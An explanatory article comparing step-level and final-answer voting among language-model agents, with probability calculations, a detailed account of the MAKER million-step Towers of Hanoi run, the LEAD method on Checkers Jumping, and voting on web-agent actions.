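Voting on each step is more accurate than voting on final answers when any mistake spoils the result and chains are long enough that most agents make one. If the wrong answers are all different, final-answer voting can match that accuracy with enough agents, but the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Final-answer voting can also be more accurate for yes-or-no conclusions, because an agent can make a mistake and still reach the right answer. These results all come from calculations that assume agents err independently, which agents built on the same model often don't.

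### Ten steps and three agents

Suppose a task has ten steps, and an agent gets each one right with probability p = 0.9 if the earlier steps are right. One agent working alone gets all ten right with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349.

Now let three agents vote on each step, and require at least two of them to be right. The probability of this is

3p² − 2p³ = 0.972,

so all ten steps come out right with probability 0.972¹⁰ = 0.753. If each agent instead completes its own chain, at least two of the three chains are right with probability 3(0.349)² − 2(0.349)³ = 0.280. Both schemes make the agents work through thirty steps in total, but the final-answer vote does worse than a single agent.

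A strict majority vote raises accuracy only when each vote is more likely right than wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.9, votes on a single step meet this condition, but the final answer of a ten-step chain is right with probability only 0.349 because mistakes accumulate. Final-answer voting therefore helps only on chains of up to six steps, and step-level voting still helps more on these. With three voters and three steps, for example, final-answer voting is right with probability 0.819 and step-level voting with probability 0.918.

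Under a strict majority rule, voting on each step does at least as well as voting on the final answer, provided that only a fully correct chain gives the right answer and that agents would answer each step the same way under either scheme. If two of three agents are right on every step of a ten-step chain, they form a correct majority at each step. Step voting can also succeed when most agents make a mistake somewhere in the chain, because different pairs of agents can be right on different steps.

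A plurality rule can succeed with fewer correct answers. If wrong answers never match, one correct answer and two wrong ones tie, and a random tie-break picks the correct one a third of the time. The table applies each rule to both schemes.

| | One agent | Vote on final answers | Vote on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority required | 0.349 | 0.280 | 0.753 |
| Wrong answers never coincide, random choice in a tie | 0.349 | 0.428 | 0.825 |

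Step-level voting needs errors to be independent between the agents voting on a step, but much less so between one step and the next. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that, however the errors at different steps are related, a chain is at most as reliable as its weakest step, and its chance of failure is at most the sum of the steps' chances of failure. If ten voted steps each fail with probability 0.028, all ten succeed with probability at least 0.72.

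Both schemes do better if an agent that cannot do a step returns nothing instead of a wrong answer, because one surviving answer is then enough. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) studies networks with this kind of failure. If each of three agents abstains on a step 10% of the time and is otherwise right, combining their answers at each step gets all ten steps right with probability 0.990, while at least one of three separate chains survives with probability 0.724. The paper's theory does not cover confidently wrong messages, which are the reason to vote.

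Engineers building computers from unreliable parts faced the same choice between triplicating the whole machine and triplicating each component. Von Neumann (1952, published 1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, showed that errors accumulate along a chain of components until the output is no better than chance. Taking a majority vote among three copies after each stage can keep the error rate low. His voting components can also fail, so the method works only if each fails less than one time in six, and his full construction requires a failure rate below 0.73%. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, derived a formula for a computer divided into m modules, which gives 0.753 and 0.280 for the example above. In their own example, a computer that would complete its task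 37% of the time reaches 95% when divided into 60 triplicated modules. With voting circuits that work 99.9% of the time, reliability peaks at about 1,000 modules and then falls, because each module adds circuits that can fail. A program that counts identical text is far more reliable than those circuits, so this limit matters mainly when a language model decides which votes match.

### How many agents a final-answer vote needs

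If the final-answer vote requires a strict majority, adding agents in the ten-step example makes the vote less accurate. With nine agents, the vote is right with probability 0.170. The same happens on yes-or-no questions, where all the wrong chains give the same answer.

If wrong agents never give the same answer, adding agents helps, because the correct answer wins as soon as two agents reach it. The vote is then right with probability 0.920 for ten agents and 0.998 for twenty.

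Long chains tend to produce many different wrong answers, because they can go wrong in many ways. Suppose each of the ten steps allows only one mistake, which an agent makes with probability 0.1. The probability that an agent makes a mistake at the first step and no other is 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.039, and the same holds for every other step. If these ten chains each end in a different wrong answer, the correct answer is nine times as likely as any one of them.

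A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows how many agents such a lead requires. Let p₁ be the probability of the correct answer, and p₂ to p_K those of the wrong ones. If the correct answer is the likeliest, then with N agents

P(the correct answer wins) ≥ 1 − Σₖ exp(−N(√p₁ − √pₖ)²), summed over k from 2 to K.

If the wrong chains in the ten-step example spread evenly over 100 answers, thirty agents are enough to guarantee a probability of 95%.

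When the correct answer leads, (√p₁ − √pₖ)² cannot exceed p₁. In a chain of s steps where every mistake spoils the answer, p₁ is pˢ, so N has to grow roughly as fast as 1/pˢ. A simpler argument gives the same growth rate. The correct answer needs at least two votes to beat wrong answers that all differ, and getting two correct chains takes on the order of 1/pˢ samples on average.

The next table gives the number of agents each kind of vote needs for a 95% chance of success at p = 0.9, assuming that no two wrong final answers match but that all wrong votes on a step agree. The assumption for the step vote is the harsher one.

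| Steps | Chance that one chain is right | Agents, final-answer vote | Agents, vote on each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 50 | 1 in 194 | about 920 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | about 179,000 | 11 |
| 200 | 1 in 1.4 billion | about 6.7 billion | 13 |

Each agent works through the whole task in both columns, so the numbers of agents also show the relative amounts of computation. The final-answer figures for long chains are still too low, since it is hard to believe that no two of 179,000 agents would reach the same wrong answer.

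Final-answer voting appears to need even more agents under bounds based on the square of the correct answer's lead, like the one from Choi and colleagues. The 100-step chain would require billions of agents under a similar bound from Aksu.

The expected number of mistakes per chain, s(1 − p), matters more than the number of steps. A 100-step chain at p = 0.99 has about the same chance of success as a ten-step chain at p = 0.9, because an agent makes one mistake on average in both. A dozen agents are enough for either chain if wrong answers rarely coincide. When p is close to 1, a final-answer vote needs about 700 agents if the average is five mistakes per chain, and about 100,000 if it is ten. Final-answer voting is therefore practical on problems that a single agent solves fairly often, such as the school mathematics on which Wang and colleagues tested self-consistency.

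Final-answer voting can also need many agents even when no agent makes random mistakes. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) considers agents that must decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Each agent is a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and may write only a number of tokens proportional to the logarithm of the string's length. If the agents split the string and combine their partial results, the number of agents needed grows in proportion to the string's length. If each agent reads the whole string and votes on the answer, the number needed grows almost exponentially. The limit on writing is essential, because an agent that could write one line per digit could keep count. The result is about dividing up work rather than voting on steps, but it shows that a vote on final answers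 cannot combine partial results the agents don't share.

### Voting until one option leads by k

The three-agent vote takes about as much effort on steps where the agents agree as on steps where they disagree. First-to-ahead-by-k voting, which Meyerson and colleagues use in MAKER, instead collects votes until one option leads by k votes.

To calculate how often the right option wins, suppose there is only one wrong option, so every mistaken vote goes to it. Take k = 2 and the votes right, wrong, right, right. This sequence ends with the right option two ahead and has probability p³(1 − p). Swapping every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, which ends with the wrong option two ahead and has probability p(1 − p)³. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second.

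Every sequence that ends in a correct decision has a mirror image like this, and always contains exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. The odds of a correct decision are therefore pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, so

P(the step is right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Meyerson and colleagues take this formula from the *gambler's ruin*, a problem in which two players start with k coins each and bet one coin at a time until one player has them all. At p = 0.9, raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct decision by nine.

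In the ten-step example, the rule does better than a fixed number of voters. With k = 2, each step is right with probability 0.988 and all ten with probability 0.885, at an average of 2.44 votes per step. Three-agent voting that stops as soon as two agents agree takes 2.18 votes per step and gets all ten right with probability 0.753. The rule needs only a few more votes because it adds them only where agents have disagreed. Raising k to 3 increases the probability of getting all ten right to 0.986, at 3.74 votes per step.

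For a chain of s steps, the probability of finishing without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The puzzle that MAKER solved takes 1,048,575 steps. If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.99 and an answer needs a lead of k votes to win a step, the chance of getting every step right is practically zero with k = 2, 0.34 with k = 3, and 0.99 with k = 4. Going from k = 3 to k = 4 raises the average number of votes per step by about a third, from roughly 3.06 to 4.08.

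The chance of success rises this sharply because raising k by one makes errors 99 times rarer. At k = 3, the group makes about one wrong decision in 970,000 steps, so a million-step task would have about one error on average. At k = 4, it makes about one in 96 million.

To find the k needed for a target probability t, Meyerson and colleagues solve the formula for k:

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1)/ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up to a whole number.

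For long chains, the required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, s. At p = 0.99, a chain can become 99 times as long before k has to increase by one vote. The table shows the smallest k that gives at least a 95% chance of finishing without an error.

| Per-step accuracy | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
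| 0.999 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1) when errors are rare. For a million steps, this is about ten votes at p = 0.9 but 210 at p = 0.6, where right and wrong votes often cancel out. Since k grows with ln s and every step needs its own vote, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. Agents can vote on the same step simultaneously, but the steps must still run in order.

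The formula assumes a single wrong option, which is the worst case. If mistaken votes spread over several options, the right one wins more often than the formula predicts, but Meyerson and colleagues know of no simple formula for this case.

The assumption that p is the same at every step is more optimistic. If a long task contains even one step where agents choose a particular wrong option 60% of the time, voting with k = 4 has only a 16% chance of getting that step right, and increasing k lowers that chance further.

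### Voting on blocks of steps

Agents can also vote on blocks of steps. Each agent completes m steps before the group votes on them, so m = 1 is voting on each step and m = s, the full length of the chain, is voting on the whole chain. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the cost of each block size, counting two votes as the same only if every action in the block matches.

An agent gets a block of m steps right with probability pᵐ. The most likely wrong block has one particular mistake and occurs with probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The right block is p/(1 − p) times as likely as that wrong one, the same ratio as for a single step, so a lead of k votes is as reliable for a block as for a step.

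The group needs more responses when it votes on blocks. The two probabilities add up to pᵐ⁻¹, so an agent returns one of these two blocks once in every 1/pᵐ⁻¹ attempts on average. The other responses contain different mistakes and, in this model, do not affect which of the two blocks wins. A block takes m times as much compute as a single step but also covers m times as much of the task, so voting on blocks takes 1/pᵐ⁻¹ times as much compute as voting on steps.

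At p = 0.999 and m = 10,000, this factor is about 22,000. Agents are very accurate on single steps, but each makes ten mistakes per block on average, so two agents hardly ever return the same block. A million-step task contains only about 105 such blocks, so voting on blocks needs a lead of two votes instead of three for a 95% chance of success. With this smaller lead, it takes about 15,000 times as much computation as voting on each step.

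Short blocks add little compute. At p = 0.999, blocks of ten steps add 0.9% and blocks of 100 add about 10%, but blocks of 1,000 multiply the total by 2.7. The increase becomes serious once the block length m approaches 1/(1 − p), the average number of steps an agent takes per mistake.

The formula also leaves out the tokens used to pass work from one agent to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a system that splits a chain into chunks of m steps and counts the summary an agent writes at a handoff against that agent's token budget. With equal total budgets, handing off often leaves less room for thinking, because an agent that spends o tokens on the summary has o/m fewer tokens for each of its steps.

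Voting on single steps can cost more than voting on blocks of steps if we add a fixed cost per call to the formula of Meyerson and colleagues. Suppose p = 0.999, and each call costs as much as five extra steps because the agent has to read its instructions and report the new state. If one unit is the cost of a step, a call for one step costs six units. With blocks of 70 steps, the cost is about 1.15 units per step, including the responses that match neither leading option. This assumes that agents stay equally accurate within a block, but Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents' outputs become less reliable as the context grows, which favours shorter blocks.

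The factor of 22,000 also does not measure how much worse self-consistency would be. Meyerson and colleagues require whole sequences of actions to match, whereas self-consistency compares only final answers, so agents that reach the same answer by different routes count as agreeing. Suppose every step of the ten-step task had two equally good options. There would be 1,024 correct chains, and an agent would produce any particular one about once in 2,900 attempts. Even if no two agents produced the same wrong chain, a vote on exact sequences would need more than 200 agents for a 95% chance of success, because two agents would have to produce the same correct chain. A final-answer vote could reach that chance with about 12 agents, because all the correct chains would support the same answer.

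Exact matching is reasonable when the task is to produce the sequence itself. In the Towers of Hanoi with a prescribed strategy, for example, each step has one correct move, and comparing only the final positions would not show whether an agent had broken the rules along the way. For a mathematics problem with several solutions, it is fairer to use the earlier comparison between agents per step and agents per final answer. Step-level voting also does better on long chains in that comparison, though by less than the block formula suggests.

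### When the vote on the conclusion wins

The calculations so far assume that an agent must get every step right to reach the right answer. But in the contract case, a judge can be wrong about one issue, or even both, and still reach the right verdict. If there was no contract and no breach, a judge who mistakenly finds one but not the other still finds the defendant not liable.

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the two procedures when there is a correct answer to find. In its model, two premises must both be true for the conclusion to hold. Each voter judges each premise correctly with probability p, independently of everything else, and draws the conclusion that follows. The table shows how often three voters with p = 0.6 reach the right verdict.

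| Actual situation | Vote on the conclusion | Vote on each premise |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.295 | **0.420** |
| One premise true | **0.855** | 0.772 |
| Both premises false | **0.931** | 0.876 |

If both premises are false, a voter wrongly finds liability only by being wrong about both, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Each voter is therefore right with probability 0.84, and a majority of the three is right with probability 0.931. When the three vote on each premise instead, the majority is right about each with probability 0.648. The resulting verdict is wrong only if the majority is wrong about both premises, which has probability 0.352² = 0.124, so it is right with probability 0.876. If both premises are true, a voter must be right about both to reach the right verdict, much as in the ten-step chain.

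Which procedure is better overall depends on how often the premises are true and how accurate the voters are. If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, the conclusion vote is right with probability 0.734 and the premise vote with probability 0.710. The premise vote becomes more accurate once each premise is true more than about 62% of the time. With better voters (p = 0.8), it is more accurate even when each premise is true half the time, with probability 0.901 of being right against 0.891 for the conclusion vote.

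These figures fit the general pattern in *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of the paper by Bovens and Rabinowicz. The premise vote is usually more accurate, but the conclusion vote tends to do better when there are few voters, their accuracy is low, and the premises are likely to be false. Small groups of inaccurate voters make many mistakes, and when the conclusion is false, those mistakes often leave the verdict unchanged.

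Bovens and Rabinowicz also distinguish between reaching the right verdict and reaching it for the right reasons. They count a premise vote as right for the right reasons if the majority is right on each premise, and a conclusion vote if a majority of voters are each right about both premises. The premise vote always does at least as well by this standard, because a majority who are right about both premises is also a correct majority on each one. In the example with p = 0.6, the premise vote reaches the right verdict for the right reasons with probability 0.420, compared with 0.295 for the conclusion vote, whichever premises are true. Most of the conclusion vote's 0.931 in the last row of the table therefore comes from cases where no majority of voters had both premises right.

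When both premises are true, adding voters helps the premise vote more than the conclusion vote. If each voter judges each premise correctly with probability p, a voter is right about the conclusion with probability p², which is below one half when p is less than about 0.707. With 101 voters and p = 0.6, the premise vote is right about 96% of the time and the conclusion vote less than 1% of the time. For ten steps, the threshold is about 0.933, which is why strict majority voting on final answers failed at p = 0.9.

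For language models, the conclusion vote's advantage matters most on yes-or-no questions with several conditions, such as whether a program meets every item in a specification. If the program fails several items, an agent needs to notice only one failure to answer correctly. When the answer is a number, two mistakes rarely combine to give the right one, so the ten-step calculation is a better guide. Even on yes-or-no questions, the reasons matter if someone has to use them. An agent that rejects a faulty program because of a fault that isn't there gives the right answer but sends the programmer to fix the wrong line.

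The result of a premise vote can also depend on how finely the question is divided. Bovens and Rabinowicz give an example in which a conclusion requires both "A or B" and "C or D". Suppose one voter accepts only A and C, another accepts only B and D, and a third accepts none. Each of the four claims loses by two votes to one, so a group that votes on them separately rejects the conclusion. But "A or B" and "C or D" each pass by two votes to one, so a group that votes on those two statements accepts the conclusion. The size of a step can change the answer as well as the amount of computation, even when the agents' opinions stay the same.

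## What did the million-step experiment show?

In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported that voting on each step let a small language model complete a task of 1,048,575 steps without an error. Their system, MAKER, solved a puzzle in which every step has one right move, and the agents received a method for finding it. The run shows that step-level voting can remove occasional random mistakes from a very long chain. It did not compare step-level voting with final-answer voting. The same voting rule later failed on a much shorter puzzle, where models kept making the same mistake at certain steps.

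### A puzzle that single models fail

In the Towers of Hanoi, a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, and MAKER's puzzle had 20 disks. Earlier in 2025, Apple researchers had proposed the puzzle as a test of reasoning models. Models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, says in its announcement that reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve.

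A model could fail because it loses track of the method or because small slips add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the second explanation. In its tests, models had to give the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled randomly so that memorised solutions would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell as it would if random errors were accumulating. Voting can correct random errors, but not a misunderstanding that most of the agents share.

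Each MAKER agent's prompt contains the rules, the positions of all 20 disks, the previous move and a strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. This strategy works for any even number of disks.

Each vote covers both the move and the resulting position, so an agent can choose the right move and still cast a wrong vote by copying the disk positions incorrectly.

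### Choosing a model by projected cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often different models got a single step wrong. The strategy determines the correct position at every point in the puzzle, so they could test a random sample of steps without running the earlier ones. They then used their voting formula to find the lead k that each model would need for a 95% chance of finishing without an error, and multiplied the expected number of votes by the price of a response. The table gives their figures, at October 2025 prices.

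| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 0.1 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1.0 | 0.40% | 4 | $4,900 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Qwen-3 | 23.42% | 15 | $11,500 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.69% | 6 | $14,600 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
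| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none | none |

GPT-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per output token as GPT-4.1-mini, but it makes so many mistakes that the whole task would cost about twelve times as much. The most accurate model, o3-mini, is also a worse choice than GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.1, because it needs the same vote lead and its tokens cost nearly three times as much. Llama-3.2-3B got no steps right, so extra votes could not help it.

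Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini, although the open model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost. They chose it because the task needs millions of calls and OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B.

With an error rate of 0.22%, an agent makes a mistake about once every 455 steps, so splitting the task into single moves would not be enough without voting. According to the formula, a lead of two votes would leave about five errors in the full solution, and a lead of three would give a 98.9% chance of no errors.

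The formula assumes that agents' errors are independent. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. This fits the assumption, since the expected number of such steps would be only about 0.05 if errors were independent. But the test could easily miss a rare step that the model often gets wrong, because a sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any particular step.

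### Discarding long and badly formatted answers

MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and generates another. Meyerson and colleagues call this *red-flagging*. A valid answer must contain a move of three whole numbers and a position in which each of the 20 disks appears exactly once. MAKER does not check whether the move is legal.

The idea is that a rambling or malformed answer signals faulty reasoning. At step 539,011, for example, one agent mistakenly treated a disk underneath the smallest one as movable. This gave it three apparently legal moves, although its instructions specified only one. It went over the same moves repeatedly and reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing its answer. Another agent, at step 950,202, needed only 256 tokens.

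About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens had errors, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers. The long answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate and did not change the lead an answer needed to win the vote.

Discarding had a larger effect on repeated errors. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps at which the first two votes were both wrong. They would expect at most one or two such steps in the whole puzzle if errors were independent and equally likely at every step. (The 0.22% error rate measured beforehand would give about five, so errors must have been rarer during the run.) The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long answers, and higher still when it tried to repair badly formatted ones, as it had in the early tests. Discarding both kinds of answer removed some of these repeated errors.

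The comparison applies different rules to the same set of answers, so it does not show whether a run that discarded no answers would have failed. When k is 3, two wrong votes are not enough to decide a step, and they may be for different answers. Repeated errors are still the main threat to the method, because a wrong answer can win only if several agents give it.

### One run without an error

For the full task, Meyerson and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the first vote on each step, so that the votes would include the model's best guess, and to 0.1 for the rest. They requested at least three votes per step in parallel. The executed solution contained all 1,048,575 moves and no errors.

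After the third vote, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The first three votes on each step therefore made up most of the total, and the few steps that needed more added very little. The formula gives an average of just over three votes per step, or about 3.2 million in total.

A simpler rule, *first-to-k*, accepts the first answer to receive k votes, even if another answer is only one vote behind. It would also have produced a perfect solution in this run. This is unsurprising because first-to-three has about an 89% chance of success at a 0.22% error rate if all wrong votes on a step agree.

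A single success is weak evidence of how often MAKER would complete the whole task on repeated runs, because a system that fails half the time could easily succeed on its only attempt. The run gives better evidence about single steps. If errors are independent, a million correct decisions in a row make it unlikely that the vote fails more than about three times per million steps. The formula predicts a far lower rate, about one failure in 93 million, which a run of this length cannot confirm.

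Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other step, and came much closer to failing than the formula suggests. The correct move was to take disk 2 from the top of the third peg and put it on disk 13, the only disk on the second peg. Some agents read the list of disks on the third peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of them wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, so their votes were split between two different answers.

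With three candidates and a lead of three, the correct answer must have had eight, nine or ten of the 18 votes. The other votes all went to the same wrong move. If the program had compared only moves, the totals would have been 8–10, 9–9 or 10–8, and the correct move would not have had the required lead in any of these cases. The correct answer won at that point only because the wrong votes were split between two positions. Meyerson and colleagues then drew more votes, and the correct answer moved further ahead of each rival.

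The discarding rule did not catch either wrong answer, because both contained all 20 disks. But both positions were illegal, with a larger disk on a smaller one, so a program that checked disk order would have rejected them.

Meyerson and colleagues do not know why a few steps have much higher error rates than the others. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or adding noise to it, so that agents are less likely to fail on the same input. They did not test this on the full task.

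### What the puzzle makes easy

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish between *insight*, coming up with a plan, and *execution*, carrying it out. MAKER tested only execution. The agents were given a complete strategy, though it was the one that models most often generate when they aren't given one. Every second step in this strategy is just to move the smallest disk clockwise.

The puzzle also suits the method in other ways. The prompt shows everything that affects the next move, so agents don't need to see earlier steps. In a software project, by contrast, the right change may depend on a decision made long before, and someone has to decide what each agent should see. Each step of the puzzle has only one right answer, so the program can count identical answers. The error rate stays about the same as the number of disks grows, so engineers can estimate the cost of a long run from a small sample.

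Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short computer program can solve the puzzle, but say they wanted to measure how reliably language models can carry out long tasks. They also defend requiring perfection against the objection that real projects can survive a few mistakes. They argue that it forces researchers to deal with rare errors they might otherwise ignore, and that some safety-critical systems cannot tolerate any errors.

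These replies justify the puzzle as a test of reliability, but they don't show where MAKER would be useful. If a task has complete instructions and one right answer at every step, an ordinary program can often do it for almost nothing. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) mention a finding that models that failed to write out the moves could write a Python function that generates them. Step-level voting would be more valuable for steps that need a language model's judgment, but those are less likely to have a single right answer.

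The method also needs someone to find steps small enough for agents to get right. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this way, or whether finding the division would take too much computation.

The experiment compares MAKER only with single agents that write out the whole solution. A final-answer vote on this task would choose among lists of a million moves, and at an error rate of 0.22%, practically none of those lists would be correct. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about tasks where single agents sometimes succeed and final-answer voting is a realistic alternative.

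### A first test without a supplied method

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let agents find the steps themselves. The task was to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, which language models often get wrong without a calculator. Every agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and other agents vote on these proposals. The system splits each part again in the same way, down to a fixed depth of five levels in this experiment. It solves the smallest parts and combines the results level by level, with a vote at each stage.

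In the Towers of Hanoi, the program counted identical answers. Here, the system instead generates 2k − 1 candidates for each decision, and separate agents vote for the one they think best. The first candidate to get k votes wins, and if none does, the one with the most votes wins. With k = 3, for example, agents choose among five candidates. This allows a vote even when all the proposals differ, but it depends on the voters' ability to judge them.

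Accuracy rose with k, reaching 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit numbers. Meyerson and colleagues call these results preliminary. The results show that agents can find a workable way to break up a problem in at least one case, but multiplication is a favourable case because it has a single right answer and there are standard ways to split it into smaller multiplications and additions.

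### The same voting rule on a harder puzzle

Pushkin and Abbé tested a design very similar to MAKER on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red checkers on the left and n blue ones on the right, with an empty cell between them. The aim is to swap the two colours. Checkers can only move forward, either by sliding into the empty cell next to them or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

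As in MAKER, the agents received the strategy, saw only the current position, and returned one move and the next position. Pushkin and Abbé ran this design with and without first-to-ahead-by-3 voting, but left out the discarding rule. The table gives the percentage of 50 runs that solved the puzzle. The last column shows LEAD, their own method.

| Model | n | Moves | No voting | Voting on each step | LEAD |
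|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

Voting often helped a great deal, but models using it never solved some versions of the puzzle. Chain length cannot explain these failures, since GPT-5.2 with voting solved the 288-move puzzle in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter 255-move puzzle.

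Pushkin and Abbé found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. In the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps, but on at least one step it was wrong more than half of the time. Extra votes do not help on such a step. In the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any step, which is low enough for voting to work.

An average error rate can hide such steps. Without voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 224-move puzzle 36% of the time, which corresponds to an average error rate of about 0.46% per step. If every step of the 255-move puzzle had that error rate, the formula would predict almost certain success with a lead of three. The cost estimates for MAKER rely on the same kind of average, so they would be badly wrong for a task like this one.

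The agents in Checkers Jumping usually chose the right move but wrote down the wrong position. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out one checker from a long row of red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's discarding rule would catch errors that a model makes consistently, but it might catch these. MAKER rejects any position that does not contain every disk exactly once, and a similar rule could reject a board with the wrong number of checkers. Pushkin and Abbé did not test such a rule, and it would not help with wrong positions that contain the right pieces, like those at step 10,241.

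LEAD (Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition) gives agents more context on difficult steps. It first collects several votes on a single step and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they disagree, agents work out the next eight steps, some from the current position and others from the previous one. The program discards attempts that contradict a step it has already accepted, then counts the remaining answers for the current step until one leads by three votes.

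Agents can do better this way because a step may be hard only when an agent starts from it. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right only about half the time when it started there, but did so reliably when it started a little earlier. Dividing a task into the smallest possible steps, as MAKER does, removes this advantage.

The extra context greatly increases token use. With o4-mini on the 195-move puzzle, LEAD used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for single-step voting. With GPT-5.2 on the 323-move puzzle, it used about 21 times as many tokens as single-step voting. LEAD can still accept a wrong answer without checking it further if all of the first votes agree on it.

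## Does step voting work when several next steps are acceptable?

Step voting is less reliable when several next steps are acceptable, because good options can split the vote and let a bad one win. In a test on website tasks, voting on each action raised the success rate on one set and lowered it on another. Agents did better when another model call chose among the proposed actions, especially when the system made that call only when the vote was divided. Other systems let each agent finish the task in its own way and then choose among the attempts. This avoids split votes on individual steps, but the system may still choose a failed attempt over a successful one.

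### How good actions lose a vote

Unlike MAKER's puzzle, tasks on websites and in code bases rarely have one right move at every step. To find a product in an online shop, an agent can search for it, open a category menu or scroll. Two agents that both search may type different words. To find a bug, one agent may read the failing test while another looks up the function the test calls.

Suppose three good actions each get 20% of the agents' proposals, and one bad action gets the other 40%. A single agent chooses a good action 60% of the time. If a program takes the most frequent of five proposals and breaks ties at random, it chooses one only 49% of the time. With 20 proposals, the figure falls to 25%, because the bad action usually gets the most votes.

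If the program could treat the three good actions as one option, five votes would choose it 68% of the time. Grouping actions is easy when they differ only in wording, as "N/A" and "Not found" do. Recognizing that a search box and a category menu lead to the same product is much harder, because that depends on pages the agents haven't opened yet. Agents can also agree on actions that are harmless but useless. If most of them vote at every step to keep scrolling down a page that doesn't contain the product, they will never finish the task.

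### Voting on web actions

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, February 2026) tested step voting with the open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, the model reads a simplified version of the web page's code and proposes one of eight kinds of action, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. The system samples N proposals, carries out the most frequent one, and repeats this on the resulting page.

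Before the votes are counted, another model call groups proposals that mean the same thing. It compares only text, such as two queries for the same search box, and is instructed to keep proposals separate when in doubt. Clicks on two different links therefore count as different actions, even if both lead to the right page.

The researchers used two main benchmarks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, with an average of 17.4 steps, and a language model judges success. The table gives success rates and the average number of tokens per task.

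| Proposals per step | WebArena-Lite | Tokens | Online-Mind2Web | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | **22.6%** | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | **43.2%** | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the first five proposals brought most of the gain, and doubling the number from ten to twenty brought no more. These figures are averages over three runs. The Online-Mind2Web figures are less certain because they come from single runs and the model that scored them can make mistakes. Still, the success rate there fell with every increase in N, and the total drop of 7.5 points, or about 22 tasks, is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

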